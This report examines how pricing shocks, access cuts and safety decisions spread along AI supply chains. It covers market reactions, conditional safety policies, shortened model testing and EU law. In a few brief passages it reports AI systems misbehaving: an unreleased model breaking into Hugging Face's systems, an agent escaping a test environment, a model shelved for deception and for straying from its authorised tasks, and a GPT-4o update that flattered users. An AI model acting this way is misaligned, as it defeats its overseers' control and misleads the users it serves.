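The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Anthropic made the cut shortly after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that this was the main reason, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Competition with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, seems a weaker explanation, because Cursor also competed with it and kept its access.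 Anthropic restored Windsurf's direct access after OpenAI's purchase fell through, which also fits Kaplan's main explanation, though Anthropic was adding capacity at the time.

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it had cut access. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it. On 19 June,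 *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (DW, 2026) still described a global shutdown.

The cause is clear in this case, but the extent of the damage is unknown. A former White House official told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find security flaws and would now have less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. Nobody counted the flaws that went undetected. The order covered only two models, so customers could return to older ones. Renting the two models through another cloud provider would presumably not have helped, because the order restricted who could use them regardless of where they ran.

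### New capabilities that everyone can sell

When a supplier improves its model, all the firms that rent it can offer the improvement on the same day. A feature that one firm spent years building may then no longer be a reason to choose its product.

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, one reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell legal information and software fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported falls of nearly 18% for Thomson Reuters, Reuters' owner, 14% for RELX and 19.7% for LegalZoom. Goodman lists Salesforce, which later bought Fin, among the software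 companies whose shares fell between 7% and 11%. Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported further falls on Wednesday.

Investors, traders and analysts blamed the plug-ins, but they weren't sure that the market had judged them correctly. One fund manager told Reuters that the market sometimes "just shoots first and asks questions later". Thomson Reuters shares had already dropped about 22% in 2025. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* noted that a Canadian bank had cut its target price for the shares from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week. It also said that the plug-ins threatened the company's software for automating legal work more than its legal database, which competitors can't get from a model supplier. None of these reports names a customer that had cancelled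 a subscription.

A small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate such effects. It covered 31 companies and several dates in early 2026, some of them linked to Anthropic's announcements. Around 24 February, trading in eight companies that service older computer systems rose to about twice the expected volume. But it also doubled in the seven comparison companies, so the cause was probably broader than a threat to the first group.

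### Shocks to chipmakers and rival developers

A new product can also affect firms upstream of its maker. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's best model on mathematics and science questions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that developers paid $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, which other analysts later questioned. A week after the release, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%.

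Market commentators explained that if developers could train and run such models so cheaply, they would need fewer chips than investors had assumed. Demand didn't fall, although the worry was reasonable. In the year to April 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Taboga suggests that cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and that newer kinds of work needed more tokens per task.

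Share prices moved differently after Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 was also close to the best models, but it was not especially cheap to use. This time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, barely moved. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how many chips AI needs, and K3 as news that customers had another supplier to choose from. The falls include the effects of everything else that happened on those days, such as company results and, in July, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga doesn't treat them as estimates of the models' effects.

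Nor could everyone who wanted K3 have it. Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity.

### How long the effects took

| First event | Effect on others | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall | 7 days |
| Anthropic gives Windsurf notice, about the start of June 2025 | Free users lose direct access to Claude | Less than a week |
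| Cursor's costs per request rise, date unknown | Cursor changes its prices on 16 June 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic releases plug-ins, 30 January 2026 | Shares in legal-information firms fall | 4 days, including a weekend |
| US government restricts two models, 12 June 2026 | All customers lose them | Same day |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Shares in rival Chinese developers fall | About a day |

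Withdrawals of access affected users fastest. Share prices also moved within days, but they reflect investors' expectations, and what investors feared for Nvidia did not happen. The only change in what customers paid has no reported starting date.

### The falling price of a given performance

Prices were already falling very fast when these events took place. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise estimates by the research group Epoch AI for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

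The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% in a quarter. A firm that builds a product on the newest model can therefore expect a rival that starts three months later to pay about a third as much for the same performance. After two years, the decline slows to 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

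Customers' bills don't necessarily fall when model prices do. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. They found that the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because buyers kept moving to better models. This is how Cursor's costs could rise while the price of any fixed level of performance fell sharply.

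The trend also makes individual cases hard to interpret. If an assistant's maker cuts its price two months after its supplier does, the maker may be passing on that cut. It may equally be responding to competitors whose costs fell by a third over the same two months, with no single announcement to explain the fall.

### Why easy switching helps buyers and hurts sellers

A buyer with high *substitutability* can escape a supplier's bad terms, but its rivals can too, and all of them can switch to a cheaper model within days of its appearance. In the example of the four support assistants, easy switching lets every firm make the same saving. The firm that found the cheaper model then keeps 2 cents of the 10-cent saving instead of 8, and its customers get the rest.

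Falling prices put pressure on firms that are slow to switch models. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the going price falls by about 19% a month, so a firm that needs a month to test a replacement ends that month paying 24% more than a rival that has already switched. The firm can't safely skip the tests, because a new model may answer customers differently.

Model developers are in the same position with their own customers. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reports that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they can leave if they find something better.

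Some customers do switch providers. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter typically keeps first place for only a few months.

### What slows the shocks down

Most firms switch less readily than that. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. When a company that hosts a model cut its price by 10%, developers' use of that model from that host rose by only slightly more than 10%. If they cared only about price, they would all have gone to the cheapest host. (This estimate is preliminary, because hosts may also change their prices in response to demand.)

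Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters, handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. According to Taboga, a customer that leaves a supplier loses or has to rebuild things such as conversation histories, connections to other software, access permissions and tests designed around a particular model. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier that it can hold legally responsible, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Individual programmers may stay with one supplier because, as Willison points out, few of them can justify paying for two $200 monthly subscriptions.

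These obstacles may be getting weaker. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers received 62% of OpenRouter traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their traffic still almost tripled, so their share fell because total traffic grew faster. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and it handled less than 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it, so customers elsewhere have probably switched more slowly.

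Long contracts can also delay a shock. According to Gülen, Cursor had multi-year deals with its model suppliers but still had to change its prices. A fixed price per token does not prevent a buyer's costs from rising when models use more tokens per task. When the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a fixed price may also protect the supplier more than the buyer.

### Suppliers that sell their own applications

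Suppliers can avoid some of this competition by selling finished products as well as models. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive chain as one with several rivals in every layer and no firm in more than one layer. The industry has been moving away from this structure. OpenAI and Anthropic sell programming assistants that compete with Cursor. Peterson reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a majority-owned company to deploy AI in businesses, and that Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will set up its systems for customers.

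These moves bring parts back inside one firm. Because Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, it can decide how much of a change in Claude's cost subscribers notice, and it can't lose access to its own model. An independent firm has neither advantage, and its supplier may become a direct competitor.

Some customers are also replacing outside models with their own. Intercom replaced rented models with its own model, Apex, for Fin's main task. Peterson cites Figure, a humanoid robot maker that decided it needed models designed for its machines, while OpenAI had much broader aims. Peterson suggests that outside AI works well when a firm can use it through a well-defined interface, but less well when the model and the product have to develop together. In the second case, firms that build their own models give up some of the savings of buying but gain protection from a supplier's decisions.

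### What researchers have measured

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by leading developers and found that, in the days around them, shares of the firms most exposed to AI outperformed those of the least exposed. A release is evidently news for many firms at once, and it is good news for AI-exposed firms more often than the fall in software shares would suggest.

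Demirer and colleagues studied how new model releases affected traffic to other models. New Sonnet models took demand mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 attracted plenty of use without immediately drawing it from competitors. This suggests that many product releases disrupt rivals much less than Kimi K3 did in the stock market.

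None of these studies measures pass-through. That would require the prices of many products built on rented models, and records of which model each product used and when. For now, the claim that modular AI spreads commercial shocks faster rests on individual cases, none of which includes a comparison with similar firms that built their own models.

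## Reports of safety decisions passing between firms

Companies seldom announce that they have skipped a test, so evidence on how safety shortcuts spread comes mostly from developers' published safety policies, press reports about testing, and interviews with engineers.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since then, three leading developers have each written that their safeguards may depend on what others do.

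| Date | Developer | Position on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | May make its adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
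| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause, and separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and critics objected immediately, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

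If every developer had this clause, they could all gradually lower their safety standards to just above those of the least careful one. The check on overall risk might not prevent this. Suppose a reckless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each similar release by another company adds half a percentage point. Each company could truthfully call its addition small, but ten such releases would add five points.

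In February 2026, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

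Anthropic now publishes plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has promised to follow those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the case of the two companies that screened files for each other, where each needed only to be sure of the other. The 2026 revision also introduced detailed public risk reports, some of which outside experts review, so Anthropic didn't loosen its policy in every respect.

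These policies may change again. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Whether one firm's cut has caused another's

Anthropic gave up its promise in 2026 because of what rivals might do, so the change isn't quite a case of imitation. The company feared that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would overtake it, but wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Catching rivals' actual shortcuts would not have removed that fear, though a reliable way to verify their safeguards might have.

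Google's response to ChatGPT is a closer match. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews through a process called the Green Lane. OpenAI's release clearly influenced Google's decision about safety reviews, but Google was reacting to a popular product and could have done the same if OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for another year.

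In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That may be partly true, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks, but automation wouldn't help with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

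The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI published its clause about rivals shortly after these reports. In the same weeks, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Either company could have been following the other, or both could have been hurrying for a common reason, such as DeepSeek's R1 or impatient investors. Dates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but internal messages might if they showed a manager citing a rival's particular omission as the reason for dropping a test.

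The public record contains a case in which competition led a company to shorten its reviews, and policies that would let companies copy a rival's safety cuts. It contains no clear case in which one company's safety cut led another to make one. In the laboratory experiment, players in the race tended to respond to an unsafe move with another, but companies seldom learn of a rival's cuts as quickly as the players did.

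### Developers that held back

A developer can delay a valuable product for safety reasons even while its rivals keep selling theirs, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version in November, so the delay lasted weeks.

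OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that by August OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost".

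Some of that caution may have had other motives. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan. A company with too little computing capacity gives up less by pausing. OpenAI was also facing resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

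Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November, nine months after dropping its formal promise to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security work could keep up. The presence or absence of a formal promise therefore doesn't reliably predict what a company will do.

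Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a company without such monitoring could therefore work 1.2 times as fast, then in the short race modelled by Han and colleagues, firms as a group would do better playing safe whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 17%, but copying would favour safe play only above 72%. OpenAI accepted the overhead anyway, perhaps because a second break-in at another company would have harmed it more than a slower schedule.

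Safety practices can also spread by imitation. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI acknowledges drawing on the idea of responsible scaling policies, which the non-profit evaluator METR first proposed and Anthropic first adopted. This written acknowledgement is better evidence of copying than exists for any safety shortcut. However, the developers' policies also came to share an exception that applies when rivals are careless.

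*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, explains how such copying might work. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He has an obvious interest in this account and names no company that changed its rules as a result. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company. That fits the race model, in which a firm with a long lead can be careful and still win.

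### Safety work left to someone else

Firms can also rely on each other's safety work even when they aren't competing. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects, before most companies had built anything on a general-purpose model. They asked about guidelines that tell developers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt they had neither the power nor the responsibility to do this, and many thought the work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. Modular design gave them a reason, because people who build a general tool don't know how others will use it, and the people who use it didn't build it.

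Such interviews show how people describe their responsibilities, but not which tests they skipped, and 27 people cannot represent an industry. But Balayn and colleagues had similar findings when they interviewed 71 people working in language-model supply chains for *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025). They found that people may trust a supplier too much or too little when they know little about the rest of the chain, or when the supplier is much more powerful than they are. The British financial firms that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances seem to be in a similar position.

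Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that the most powerful firms benefit from this vagueness, because others bear the risks that nobody has accepted. Courts can still hold the firm at the end of the chain liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A few such rulings might persuade companies to test their own chatbots, but they give upstream suppliers less reason to be careful.

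### Why good parts can make a bad product

Relying on a supplier's tests can be a mistake even if the supplier did them honestly and well. Neumann and Singh give the example of a company that offers its staff a chatbot for mental-health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work and sends everything to an outside crisis-detection service, which flags a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report, even though the employee was only having a bad week.

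Every component might have passed its own tests. Suppose the outside service detects 95% of real crises and wrongly flags only 5% of other messages, and that 1% of messages come from people in crisis. Out of 10,000 messages, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so 84% of its alarms will be false. That would be acceptable if an alarm only made the chatbot show a helpline number. But if each alarm sends an employer a formal report, hundreds of people may regret having used the service. The supplier can't discover this problem through its own tests, because it doesn't know what the customer will do with an alarm.

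Neumann and Singh accept that testing the finished chatbot would reveal the unnecessary reports. But testers who see only the final output may not be able to tell whether the retrieved messages, the crisis service or the rule that triggers a report caused them. They may also miss combinations of components that occur only in use, especially if an AI agent chooses its tools while it works. Neumann and Singh propose tracing how each component changes the data as it passes through the system, which requires suppliers to share information they usually keep private. The paper offers an argument and an invented example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

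### Flaws and safeguards that reach other products

*Inheritance* is well documented in image generators. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled links to more than five billion images, and developers used parts of this collection to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Other developers built models and apps on Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that the collection included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Thiel had compared the collection with existing databases of known illegal images, and the same check could have caught many of these images before anyone trained a model.

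LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this could not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel advised people to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. The case shows that the effects of an omitted check can reach products several steps downstream. It is unclear from this case how much those images affected what the products generated, because a model can also combine what it has learned from legal images.

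A supplier can change a hosted model much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because other results looked good. Custom assistants that outside developers had built within ChatGPT presumably changed too, while customers using a fixed earlier version through the API would not have been affected. The case shows how a fault could reach other companies' products, but the extent is unclear because OpenAI's account doesn't cover harm at those companies.

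Protection can spread between firms by the same route. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes how the company extended its safeguards to block requests for new ways to break widely used encryption, so its customers didn't each have to build a filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company required stronger safeguards for Astra because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. A small business that rents such a model, such as a bicycle shop, gets protection it could not have built itself.

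Safeguards at a hosted model can also block legitimate work. Part of a company's encryption-testing product might stop working, and the company would have little say over it. Protection is less certain with open-weight models. Intercom runs Apex itself, so the original developer can't screen Fin's conversations, and Intercom has to supply any checks that the model doesn't already contain.

### Duties along the chain in EU law

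The EU's AI Act assigns duties to firms at several points in the chain. Since August 2025, the maker of a general-purpose model has had to document it and give downstream builders enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Shur-Ofry, in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, summarises these duties (Article 53) and the stricter ones for models that could cause harm on a very large scale (Article 55). Makers of these higher-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is higher-risk in this sense if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

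A company that trains someone else's model further doesn't usually take on the maker's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, it takes them on only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing used for the original. Intercom probably falls well below that with Apex. The makers of many open-weight models are also exempt from giving builders documentation, unless the model is in the high-risk group under Article 55. A builder can therefore be entitled to little information from a model's maker while having to tell others little about the model itself.

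Most duties for finished products depend on what the product is for. A shop's support assistant mainly has to tell customers they are talking to a machine. A system that selects job applicants or evaluates employees counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, a requirement that directly addresses *reliance*. These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

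Shur-Ofry objects to sorting products by their area of use because an error in a search engine or an email program, neither of which is normally high-risk, can end up in a hospital's records or in the text that trains the next model. She suggests also considering how closely a system is connected to others. That would bring widely shared models under closer supervision, but a regulator would need a map of these connections, which nobody has yet.

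Article 55 makes no exception for a company whose rival has released something riskier, so it limits how far a developer could use a clause like OpenAI's in Europe. California's law is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the framework can permit lower safeguards when a rival cuts its own. Putting duties on both makers and builders also helps avoid the result Laufer and colleagues found, in which a weak rule for the builder alone makes the product less safe.

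### Proposals for common limits

The heads of the two companies with the most explicit clauses about rivals now want rules for everyone. Amodei proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

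OpenAI suggests that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. To measure progress, the company favours *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Without checks, each company would still have to guess what the others were doing, and the same uncertainty led Anthropic to abandon its promise.

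| Measure | Route it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information for downstream builders (EU) | Reliance | Builders may not check it, and many open-weight makers are exempt |
| Testing and risk reduction for the largest models (EU) | Inheritance | Omits smaller models and faults that later training adds |
| Written agreements with suppliers (EU) | Reliance | Only for high-risk products |
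| Tests of the assembled product (Neumann and Singh) | Reliance | Suppliers must reveal how their parts work |
| Audits and evaluators inside companies (Amodei) | Imitation and inheritance | Most effective if every leading developer accepts them |
| Limits on speed or ability (Amodei, OpenAI) | Imitation | Hard to measure and enforce across borders |

The most ambitious proposals address imitation among a few developers. They would do little for a retailer that assumes its supplier has tested everything, although there is stronger evidence for this kind of reliance than for imitation.

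Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and inspectors cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new competitor, and a limit on everyone's pace helps whoever is already ahead. Anthropic has said regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, but someone would have to decide which developers count as small.

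A rule can benefit both the company that asks for it and the public. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, firms sometimes earned more under rules that made their product safer. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the rules kept out new developers who could show that their models were safe, or if they let Anthropic do things its rivals could not. Amodei's outline is too general to show whether the rules would do either, which will depend on where a law sets its thresholds and who inspects the companies.
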